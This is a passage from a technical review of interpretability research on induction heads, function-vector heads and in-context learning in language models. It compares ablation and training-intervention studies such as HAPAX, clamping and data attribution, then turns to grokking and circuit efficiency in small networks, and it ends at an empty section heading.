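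Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, both much larger than the models Olsson and colleagues had ablated. They ranked all the heads in each model by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3% by mean ablation. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so 1% is about ten. For comparison, they removed random heads from the same layers.

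Their tasks use arbitrary labels. In the repetition task, "X H X H" has the label "Foo" because it repeats a pair of letters, while a random string such as "Z E W F" has the label "Bar". In one of the word tasks, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The examples never include the same fruit or animal as the query, so the model can't solve the word task by matching exact words. The table gives percentage accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would give about 50%.

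| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fruit and animal | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, fruit and animal | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 32%, comes from Llama-3-8B, which fell 31.6 percentage points on repetition. That is about 26 points more than it fell when random heads were removed. In InternLM2-20B, the largest drop from removing 1% of heads was 18.2 points, on a task with strings such as "V D D D". The damage also depends on how many examples the model is given. On the word task, removing 1% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 11 points with five examples but only 3 with ten.

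Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, such as telling subjective sentences from objective ones. They measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. On the subjectivity task, removing the 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads with the highest prefix-matching scores reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task the benefit fell by 113%, so the damaged model did worse with examples than without them. On a hate-speech task, there was no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

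To test whether the induction pattern itself mattered, the researchers left the heads in place but blocked their attention to the tokens an induction head would attend to. On the repetition task, blocking the pattern in 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% from removing them. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it in 3% of heads left accuracy at 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when those heads were removed. This is possibly because a blocked head still attends to other tokens, and what it copies from them may reduce accuracy more than the average output that replaces a removed head's.

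The blocking experiment is not specific to induction. On the letter tasks, the blocked positions were the labels, colons and line breaks, so blocking them would also have impaired a head that worked out the task by reading the labels, without doing induction.

### Heads that encode the task

Such heads exist, and Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them directly with induction heads. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head has an output that encodes the task shown by the examples, such as "give the opposite of this word". To find these heads, they used a test from earlier research:

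1. Run the model on many prompts with ten correct examples of a task, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1. The head's function-vector score is how much this raises the model's output for the correct answer.

If the examples pair "hot" with "cold" and "up" with "down", shuffling might pair "hot" with "down". A high-scoring head can restore some of the missing information about opposites. Yin and Steinhardt also summed the average outputs of the top 2% of these heads and inserted the sum into the model while it read shuffled prompts. In most of the models, this recovered most of the accuracy the model had with correct examples.

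They then removed between 1% and 20% of heads by mean ablation and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap was wider in larger models. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had about the same effect.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate groups. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, that would be one to three heads out of about 20. But the two scores are correlated. In most of the models, the top induction heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for function-vector score, and the top function-vector heads were at around the same percentiles for induction score.

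Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it substantially.

### Why the results differ

Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of score the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones. In models above 345 million parameters, removing function-vector heads did more harm when they measured few-shot accuracy, but removing induction heads did more harm when they used the in-context learning score. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same reversal in three other models and gives results that explain it. Just past the first few tokens of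 a text, removing function-vector heads does more harm, but this harm soon levels off, while the harm from removing induction heads keeps growing with position.

The in-context learning score does not change when removing heads raises the loss equally at the 50th and 500th tokens. If removing function-vector heads adds 0.3 nats at both tokens, the score stays the same. If removing induction heads adds 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.25 at the 500th, the score falls by 0.2, although the total increase in loss is smaller. Olsson and colleagues chose a score that suits induction heads well, so their result for small models may be correct without telling us much about few-shot learning.

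The choice of score cannot explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier ablations of induction heads also removed heads that encode the task. This is plausible for large ablations but less so for small ones, because in the seven models without overlap, the exclusion rule changes nothing until researchers remove more than 2% of the heads. Their suggestion could explain the 31.6-point drop in Llama-3-8B only if some of the model's ten or so strongest induction heads also encode tasks. Crosbie and Shutova didn't measure function-vector scores, so their results don't show whether any of them do.

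The difference in tasks probably explains more. In all of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer is one of a few labels that already appear in the prompt. A model can find an example that resembles the query and copy its label, which is a loose form of induction. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from earlier research on function vectors, and they say the answer to each query is not in the prompt. Copying helps little on such tasks, often called abstractive, because the model has to produce the answer itself. To do that, it needs to know which task the examples demonstrate, and function-vector heads supply that information.

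Yin and Steinhardt's comparison also favours function-vector heads. They choose these heads for their causal effect on few-shot answers, but choose induction heads for where they attend on random tokens, so it is not surprising that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy. They used separate tasks for selecting heads and testing the ablations, which guards against heads that happen to suit particular tasks but does not remove this difference in selection. Their more informative result is that removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads when they left the function-vector heads in place.

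That result may not hold for every model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that uses the same layers repeatedly. At larger shares of heads removed, removing only induction heads lowered few-shot performance more in the last two models than in the ordinary one. In all three, removing function-vector heads still lowered performance more than removing induction heads did.

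A direct test would measure both scores in Llama-3-8B and remove only the induction heads with low function-vector scores. If accuracy on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks still fell sharply, the tasks would explain the disagreement. If it hardly fell, overlap between the two kinds of head would be the better explanation.

### Compensation and origins

Ablations can understate a head's importance when another head does the same job. Suppose two heads each add 5 to the score of the right token, and 100 other tokens have a score of zero. With both heads, the loss is close to zero. Removing either one raises it to about 0.5, while removing both raises it to 4.6. The two separate increases add up to less than a quarter of the increase from removing both. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and warn that this can hide the importance of heads with similar roles. The model also rescales its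 vectors before the final prediction, which can hide their importance further.

When heads work in sequence, adding up the effects of separate ablations can overstate their combined contribution. An induction head and the previous-token head that feeds it may both be necessary for the same skill, so fully ablating either one could destroy it, and the sum would count that loss twice. Crosbie and Shutova also point out that removing one part of a model cannot show that it is the only part responsible.

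Ablating a finished model also cannot show how a skill arose. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000. The function these heads serve at the end of training therefore can't explain the first improvement in few-shot accuracy, even though removing them from the finished model lowers that accuracy the most.

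Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started as induction heads. Their induction scores were high early in training, then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction, but this is less striking because function-vector scores were low until long after induction heads had formed.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some function-vector heads lose their high induction scores during training. In the one they favour, induction gives the model a simple way to use examples, and some heads later replace it with a better one. In the other, these heads continue to do induction, but their induction scores fall because they divide their attention among more tasks. They object to the second explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which is hard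 to explain if the useful heads depend on combining both functions. The first explanation also has a difficulty, because some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

Induction heads may help a model develop few-shot learning and then become unnecessary for it. If so, ablating them after training would make them look dispensable, even though the skill might never have developed without them. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. Researchers could also make induction heads less likely to form by leaving the tokens that copying would predict out of the training loss.

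## Training experiments on induction heads

Researchers can test whether a skill would have developed without induction heads by changing training so that the heads are easier to form, harder to form or less useful, and comparing the result with an ordinary run. These experiments are good evidence that learning to copy causes the early jump in the in-context learning score. They also show that models can learn many other few-shot tasks with much less copying.

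### Supplying the previous token

The smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues introduced make induction heads easier to build by blending each key with the one before it. Every attention score then becomes a blend too:

score of position j = s × (match with the token at j) + (1 − s) × (match with the token at j − 1)

When a head learns an s near 0, each token's key comes mostly from the token before it. At the second "Mrs" in "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs", a head whose query matches the current token therefore gives its highest score to "Dursley", which follows the first "Mrs". The blend doesn't change the values, so the head copies "Dursley".

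With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text well and two-layer models did so sooner, as one would expect if ordinary models first had to form a previous-token head. But blended keys also let any head look for a pair of tokens, such as "New York", instead of a single token, and some of the improvement may come from that. Because the experiment only makes the circuit easier to build, it doesn't show what a model would learn without the circuit.

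### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* investigates why the circuit forms so abruptly. Its two-layer network receives two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and must output that character's label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. Loss first levelled off at 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because the network had learned to choose one of the two labels in the prompt but not how to tell which was correct. It then dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed.

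The researchers' explanation starts from a toy problem in which three quantities have to be learned together because only their product matters. It works even with single numbers. Suppose the product abc should equal 1 and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

rate of change of a = (1 − abc) × b × c

If all three numbers start at 0.01, this rate is only about 0.0001. Each number's growth depends on the other two, so all three barely change for most of the roughly 98 units of time they take to reach 0.5. If c is 1 from the start, a and b take about 4 units. If b and c are both 1, a takes only 0.7, and its curve has no plateau.

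To look for such interacting parts in the real network, the researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they forced one part of the circuit to behave ideally throughout training and let the rest learn around it. For example, they clamped the matching step by making a second-layer head attend only to the correct label. They clamped activity instead of weights because networks with different random starting weights store the same information along different directions. Putting a trained first layer into a new network sped up learning much more when both networks had the same starting weights.

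The table shows what happened in a network with a single active second-layer head.

| Clamped | Still to be learned | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop |
| First-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Drop takes about 38% as long |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, drop takes about 25% as long |
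| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The researchers conclude that the abrupt change comes from three parts, each of which the model learns smoothly when the others are in place: passing on the previous token, matching, and copying the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly overlooked copying because they assumed it was easy, but it can determine when the whole transition happens. When the number of possible labels increased, copying took longer to learn but matching did not. Increasing the number of characters slowed the learning of matching without affecting copying. Either change delayed the drop in loss.

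Clamping also showed that curves made from ordinary checkpoints can mislead. The researchers took checkpoints from a normal run, gave the induction head an ideal attention pattern at each one and measured the remaining loss. The loss dropped abruptly, even though this measure was meant to isolate the learning of the copying step. When they clamped the same pattern from the start of training, the model learned copying smoothly. The toy problem explains the difference. In a normal run, a hardly moves until b and c have grown, so a plot of a alone has a plateau and a jump caused by b and c. The researchers therefore count progress measures as correlational, even when computing them involves intervening on every checkpoint.

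They used the same tools to find out why the network develops several induction heads. Removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads after training lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other one made almost no difference. When they trained the network with only one of these heads active, it took longer to learn the task but still solved it, whichever head they chose. The extra heads therefore speed up learning, which they could not have discovered by removing heads from the finished network.

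These results all concern when the circuit forms. The task can only be solved by looking up the label in the prompt, so the experiment cannot show whether any broader skill depends on induction heads.

### Three parameters out of nineteen

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) simplifies a similar task enough to describe the whole course of training with a few numbers. The model reads a list of items and labels and must give the label of one item. It has two attention layers with one head each, and every layer stores its output in a separate slot instead of adding it to a shared vector. If each item has D dimensions, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64.

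They prove that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions in this space, however large D is. The proof relies on symmetry. The items are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all of them together leaves the training data statistically unchanged. The average gradient therefore can't favour any direction either, and a block of weights that acts on items can only scale them all by the same factor. The same holds for labels. Blocks that act on positions can also apply a fixed transformation that links each label's position to that of its item. This leaves three parameters in the first layer, twelve in the second and four in the output.

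Three of the 19 grew large as the loss dropped. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches, and the third outputs that label. Together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues removed the other 16 and trained only these three, the loss dropped in nearly the same way, but slightly earlier. So in this model, the circuit can form without the help of temporary structures.

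Larger networks may get such help. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* reports that forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning. The researchers suspect that some of those heads normally make copying easier to learn. The proof by Muşat and colleagues also assumes that all weights start at zero and that every update uses the entire data distribution. Their trained networks still showed the predicted structure with ordinary gradient descent.

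Their prediction about timing does not hold for language models. They prove that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length quadruples the time. In the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models, doubling the context size raises the number of tokens needed by 30%, but each update also contains twice as many tokens, so the number of updates falls by about 35%. One likely reason for the difference is that the simplified model learns only from its final prediction, and a longer list gives it more wrong labels to attend to, while a language model learns from every position, and longer texts give it more repetition to learn from.

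### Deleting and duplicating training texts

Researchers can also influence the formation of induction heads through the training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training text contributes to a particular head, using the formula

influence = −(gradient of the text's loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the head's score)

Training on a text moves the weights against the gradient of the text's loss. H describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse corrects the size of the move in each direction. Multiplying the corrected move by the gradient of the head's score predicts how much the score will rise. Chen and colleagues included only the head's own weights in the calculation, so it leaves out any effect a text has through earlier heads.

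They tested these estimates by retraining four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the period in which induction heads form. Deleting the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, and duplicating these texts made them form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random texts made little difference. The influential texts were highly repetitive and included LaTeX, XML, database entries and gibberish strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

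No particular text triggers the change, and the repetitive texts mainly affect how quickly it happens. Influential texts were spread evenly through training, and those from one stage also worked at another. When Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the texts in the critical period, the heads' scores still kept rising, and the altered runs ended with scores similar to those of the ordinary runs. These results are further evidence against the idea that an unusual run of texts caused the phase change in all of Olsson and colleagues' models at once.

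The in-context learning score changed along with the induction heads, improving when Chen and colleagues duplicated the influential texts and worsening when they deleted them. Their version of the score is slightly different and compares the 500th token with the average of the first 50. They describe the result as direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, but acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible.

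The experiment shows that repetitive text speeds up both the formation of induction heads and the improvement in the in-context learning score, but not that one causes the other. The intervention changed the data, and repetitive data favors every mechanism that exploits repetition, including any that the prefix-matching score doesn't detect. The heads and the in-context learning score could therefore each be responding to the data. Finding out whether other kinds of in-context learning also depend on copying requires a test that the model cannot pass by copying.

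### Training with no reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, kept the training texts but changed which tokens count towards the loss. Their method, HAPAX, is named after the hapax legomenon, a word that occurs only once in a text. A token does not count if it and the token before it appeared together, in that order, earlier in the context. The model still receives the token as input, but predicting it correctly does not lower the loss. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, "Dursley" would not count the second time it followed "Mrs", but the first "Potter" after "Mrs" would.

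They trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens and from the same random start. In the HAPAX model, 31.7% of the tokens did not count. The effect on induction was large:

- In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, and they did so abruptly. In the HAPAX model only one head did, and prefix matching developed gradually, over 1,800 steps.
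- At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.
- Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six made the token they attended to less likely. In the ordinary model, two of the ten did.

The third result suggests that HAPAX penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the next token has never followed the current token earlier in the text. Copying an earlier continuation is always wrong there, so training teaches the model to avoid it. Consistent with this, the HAPAX model got worse at continuing repeated passages of ordinary text as training went on.

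To test whether the HAPAX model copied badly because it had fewer tokens to learn from, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens in each text, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this control model continued repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model, so having fewer tokens does not explain the poor copying. The control model's loss on held-out text was 2.70, close to the ordinary model's 2.67, whereas the HAPAX model's was 3.76, so predicting repetition accounts for a large part of what a language model learns early on. If the whole difference between the HAPAX and ordinary models came from the tokens HAPAX leaves out, the HAPAX model's loss on each of them would be about 3.4 nats higher, which means it would give the right token about one thirtieth of the probability that the ordinary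 model does.

The control run stopped at step 5,000, when the HAPAX model's copying accuracy was 86% below the ordinary model's. By the end of training the gap had narrowed to 66%, so the HAPAX model apparently regained some ability to copy. It may have learned this from nearly identical tokens, such as "National" with and without a space in front, which HAPAX's rule treats as different. A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored pairs of similar tokens, which excluded 52.5% of the training data and lowered copying accuracy by 89%.

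### Few-shot learning with little copying

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples in each prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right answer often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score by copying it. They therefore ran a second test in which no example had the same answer as the question. The table gives percentage accuracy for both models and for a larger pair with 2.8 billion parameters.

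| Tasks | Ordinary 1B | HAPAX 1B | Ordinary 2.8B | HAPAX 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34, any examples | 20.6 | 19.5 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| All 34, answer kept out of examples | 15.1 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 30.3 |
| Word forms and meanings (4), any examples | 30.3 | 39.8 | 36.1 | 41.8 |
| Translation (8), any examples | 4.3 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| Classifying sentences (3), any examples | 39.2 | 9.4 | 41.2 | 23.2 |
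| Classifying sentences (3), answer kept out | 4.7 | 18.1 | 12.7 | 55.6 |

The two 1B models did about equally well on average when the examples were unrestricted. When the examples left out the answer, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a significant difference. At 2.8B, it did better on all 29 such tasks.

The HAPAX model's advantage of 22.1% to 15.1% probably overstates how much better it learned the tasks. Keeping the answer out of the examples penalises a model that tends to copy, but it also helps one that has learned to avoid copying. If a task has two labels and all five examples have the one that is wrong for the test item, a model that avoids repetition will tend to pick the right label even if it hasn't learned the task. On a sentiment task, keeping the answer out raised the HAPAX 1B model's score from 17.4% to 36.8% and lowered the ordinary model's from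 64.6% to 2.7%, so neither result is a clean measure of understanding sentiment.

Tasks with many possible answers avoid this problem because the right one rarely appears in the examples. On the four tasks about word forms and meanings, the averages barely changed between the two tests, and the HAPAX model led by about 10 points at 1B. It formed past tenses with 78.2% accuracy, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and named capital cities with 42.3% against 29.6%. It did worse at capitalising whole words, with 59.0% against 78.2%. Part of its lead may come from the way HAPAX averages the loss. With 31.7% of the tokens left out, each remaining token carries 1.46 times its usual weight, so the model gets more training on predictions that require something other than copying.

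When the answer was kept out, both models began to improve at about the same point in training. In two more pairs of runs, accuracy in both kinds of model stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose. The ordinary models' in-context learning score peaked earlier, at step 1,600. Copying therefore comes first in ordinary training, but weakening it did not delay the abstractive skill. Function-vector heads, which encode the task, also formed in the HAPAX model and mattered for its few-shot accuracy.

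### What the HAPAX models rule out

In the HAPAX experiments, few-shot learning on the abstractive tasks tested developed on time without the sudden arrival of many strong induction heads. That arrival is therefore not necessary for these tasks, at least for models of this size, although Olsson and colleagues' plots suggest that it makes few-shot learning in general possible.

The results support the narrower claim that learning to copy produces the jump in the in-context learning score. The score never jumped in the HAPAX models. In the additional runs, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then turned negative, even as the models got better at abstractive tasks. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed the score using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th, the ordinary model's score had no sudden jump either. The narrower claim also explains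 why the score changed along with induction heads when Chen and colleagues deleted and duplicated repetitive texts.

Few-shot tasks whose answer is in the prompt depend on copying. When asked to pick the first of three words, the ordinary 1B model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%. For picking a person's name out of a sentence, the figures were 72.0% and 19.9%. However, HAPAX training removed the incentive to copy by any mechanism, so these results cannot separate the contribution of induction heads from that of other copying mechanisms.

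A weaker form of the original hypothesis could still be true. The HAPAX model kept one strong prefix-matching head and some ability to copy, which may have been enough to help other skills develop. The stricter version of HAPAX addresses this possibility only in part. It averaged 10.9% on the abstractive tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model, though it named capitals almost equally well (29.1% against 29.6%). But it learned from less than half of the tokens, and there was no control that masked as many tokens at random, so it is unclear whether the lower average came from the loss of copying or the loss of data.

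A better test would prevent induction heads from forming at all, which may be feasible in tiny models. Şahin and colleagues report that Wang and Murfet, in *Patterning* (2026), could make induction form sooner, later or not at all in a model with 3 million parameters by changing how much selected tokens counted in training. But a model that small would probably be too weak for these few-shot tasks.

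The main HAPAX comparison also uses only one random start. Two additional pairs of runs agree with it, but they used different hardware and numerical precision. Accuracy is low on many tasks. Both 1B models translated only about 2% of Polish words correctly, and their accuracies on antonyms were 0.7% and 2.2%. Results from these models can show that a simple few-shot skill appears without much copying, but more demanding forms of in-context learning may develop differently.

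### Extra practice at copying

If induction heads were the limiting factor in few-shot learning, training a model on more copying should improve it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* reports a test of this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The researchers inserted snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. A snippet came before half of the natural texts at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixed the two kinds of snippet. Every model of a given size had the same training budget, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

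Training with snippets brought no consistent benefit. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best 1B model trained with snippets averaged 24.3%, and the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2%. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list, the natural-text model was clearly better at 1B. It was also better at predicting ordinary text, with a lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 14.1, compared with 14.9.

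The paper says the snippets reliably strengthened induction heads without making them useful. Its measurements support this only for the smaller models, where training with snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers. At 1B, 12 of the heads examined in the natural-text model had a positive copying score, against 6 in the best model with snippets, and the natural-text model's induction heads peaked in earlier layers. The results for the largest models therefore can't show whether stronger induction heads improve few-shot learning, because the snippets did not strengthen the heads there. The loss of natural text may also have hidden a small benefit from the snippets.

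The researchers then removed the strongest induction heads from each layer. At 1B, this lowered accuracy on the simpler few-shot tasks by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 14.5% in the model with forward snippets. Removing random heads lowered it by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. The researchers infer that natural text leads a model to rely on a few induction heads, while snippets lead it to rely on more. The difference supports this inference but is modest, and the measurements are noisy. In the smallest natural-text model, removing random heads raised accuracy by 17.0%. The researchers also chose the heads by induction score alone, so some may have been function-vector heads as well.

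Training on reversed copying produced almost no heads with the mirrored attention pattern, possibly because a position in a transformer has no access to later tokens. Suppose the text contains "Mrs Dursley". When "Mrs" appears again, an ordinary induction head attends to the earlier "Dursley", which can store the fact that "Mrs" came before it. In the mirrored pattern, a later "Dursley" would attend to the earlier "Mrs", which would have to store the fact that "Dursley" comes next. A model can still copy in reverse by attending to the earlier "Dursley" and reading the stored "Mrs", so rewarding a behaviour in training does not determine which attention pattern will produce it.

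### Penalising an attention pattern

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly by adding the average prefix-matching score to the training loss. When they measured the score on separate sequences of random tokens, the prefix-matching pattern disappeared on those sequences but remained on natural text. When they measured it on the training text, the score fell in both settings, but the model could still copy repeated random tokens because its heads had learned to get the information from one position further along.

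This last model learned to copy in a slightly different way, but someone looking only at a plot of its prefix-matching score would conclude that it had not learned induction. The score is a good sign of copying in ordinary training, but not when training acts on the score itself.

The researchers also tried resetting the weights of any head whose induction score rose above 0.3. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way ended up with three times as many induction heads as an ordinary one. Models keep learning to copy as long as the data rewards it, so the researchers decided to change the reward.

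In models that fill in masked words, by contrast, suppressing an attention pattern during training harmed the grammatical abilities that normally develop after it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) studied this pattern, which follows the grammatical structure of sentences and, like induction heads, appears abruptly. The experiments changed it mainly by adding a term to the loss, as *What needs to go right for an induction head?* points out. Şahin and colleagues cite the work as a case in which an early structure is necessary for a later skill.

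The failed penalty on induction heads helps to interpret this result. If a skill survives such a penalty, that is only weak evidence that the computation was unnecessary, because the model may have found another way to do it. If the skill is harmed, that is stronger evidence that the computation was needed, because the model found no adequate substitute. But it is not conclusive, since a penalty on attention can disrupt other things the same heads do. With that reservation, grammar in masked models seems to depend on the structure that forms before it, while abstractive few-shot learning does not depend on the abrupt formation of induction heads. In ordinary training, both cases show an abrupt internal change followed by a new skill, so the difference is visible only in the altered runs.

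## Training experiments on grokking

Nanda and colleagues argue that weight decay both helps the Fourier circuit form and later removes the memorised answers. The restricted and excluded loss curves fit this account, but they come from a run with constant weight decay. Testing it requires training networks with different amounts of weight decay and data, or with a different loss or optimiser.

### Changing the weight decay and the data

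The network that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay never generalised, apparently because the circuit never formed. With weight decay at 0.3 instead of the usual 1, networks grokked later, and at 3 they grokked earlier. (The paper gives average times of about 3,000 epochs for 0.3 and 20,000 for 3. This contradicts its own description, so the two figures are probably swapped.)

Among other kinds of regularisation, dropout at rates of 20% and 50% produced grokking in all three runs at each rate, but a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights never did. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the Fourier algorithm has to spread it over many. If so, pressure towards small weights is not enough by itself to produce grokking.

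The amount of training data had an equally large effect. These are the results for addition modulo 113 with the usual weight decay:

| Share of all pairs used for training | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20% | 1,277 to 2,554 | No grokking within 40,000 epochs |
| 30 to 50% | 3,831 to 6,385 | Grokking, sooner with more data |
| 60 to 90% | 7,661 to 11,492 | Training and test loss fall together |

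The networks in the last row also learned variants of the Fourier algorithm, so a network can learn the circuit without a long period of memorisation first.

The number of training pairs is not the whole explanation, though. With a modulus of 401, networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalised immediately at every weight decay from 0.3 to 8, which Nanda and colleagues attribute to the larger training set. But networks trained on 10% of the pairs never generalised, even though that is about 16,000 pairs, four times as many as in the main run.

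A two-layer attention-only network showed the same contrast when trained to continue repeated random sequences, the task that induction heads solve. When the network saw new sequences at every step, training and test loss dropped sharply together as induction heads formed. When it saw only 512 sequences, it fitted those first and generalised later. A circuit can thus form abruptly with or without grokking, and in these experiments limited data caused test performance to lag behind training performance.

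### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned the idea behind weight decay into a theory with testable predictions. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. Training minimises

total loss = cross-entropy + α × ½ × (weight norm)²

where the cross-entropy is the ordinary loss, the weight norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Suppose a memorising circuit and a Fourier circuit give the right answers the same lead on the training pairs, with weight norms of 40 and 30. Their cross-entropy is the same, but the penalty is 800α for the first and 450α for the second. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the Fourier circuit and weakening the other, even when every training answer is already correct.

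According to the theory, grokking needs a circuit that generalises, is more efficient than memorisation and takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these three conditions are sufficient using two fixed lookup tables, one correct on every input and one correct only on the training examples. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed. Test loss fell after a delay when all three conditions held. It never fell when the general table was less efficient, and it fell without delay when the network learned both tables equally fast. These results show that the theory is coherent, but the researchers built the slow learning into the model and do not explain why real Fourier circuits take longer to develop.

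The theory predicts that the size of the training set affects whether the network memorises or learns to add. Each additional pair makes memorisation less efficient, while a circuit that adds correctly handles new pairs with no loss of efficiency. There should therefore be a critical size at which the two are equally efficient, and below which training should favour memorisation.

To measure each circuit separately, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data that Fourier terms made up over 95% of the size of their scores. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, but the generalising networks did not. Efficiency also varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

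They then tried to make a network lose its ability to generalise by training it on the whole addition table and then continuing on only a small part of it. If that part was large enough, accuracy on the other pairs stayed high, but below a fairly sharp threshold it dropped almost to zero. They call this drop ungrokking. The threshold was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay they plotted, as the theory predicts, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both the memorising and generalising circuits without changing which one is penalised less.

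Ungrokking, in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising, is better causal evidence than the original curves. The network already had a working circuit, so the difficulty of finding one cannot explain the change. The agreement between different strengths of weight decay is less conclusive, because the curves would also agree if weight decay had no effect. Only a comparison with zero weight decay can show whether it has one.

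Near the critical size, the two circuits might also balance, leaving accuracy at an intermediate level. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with partial generalisation, one of them at 83% accuracy. Others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. The researchers suspect that many of the networks that ended with partial generalisation would also have generalised fully with more training.

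These long runs suggest that some networks that never generalised in the shorter experiments may have needed more training. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 20% of the pairs had 2,554 examples, more than any of these 200, so they may have needed longer than 40,000 epochs. The same may be true for a modulus of 53, where networks failed to generalise with a weight decay of 1 but grokked with 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay was needed to make the general solution preferable. On Varma and colleagues' theory, the strength of weight decay affects only the speed of grokking, so the networks with a weight decay of 1 should also have generalised eventually if their training set was above the critical size. Longer runs with a weight decay of 1 would help to decide between these explanations.

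### Grokking while the weights grow

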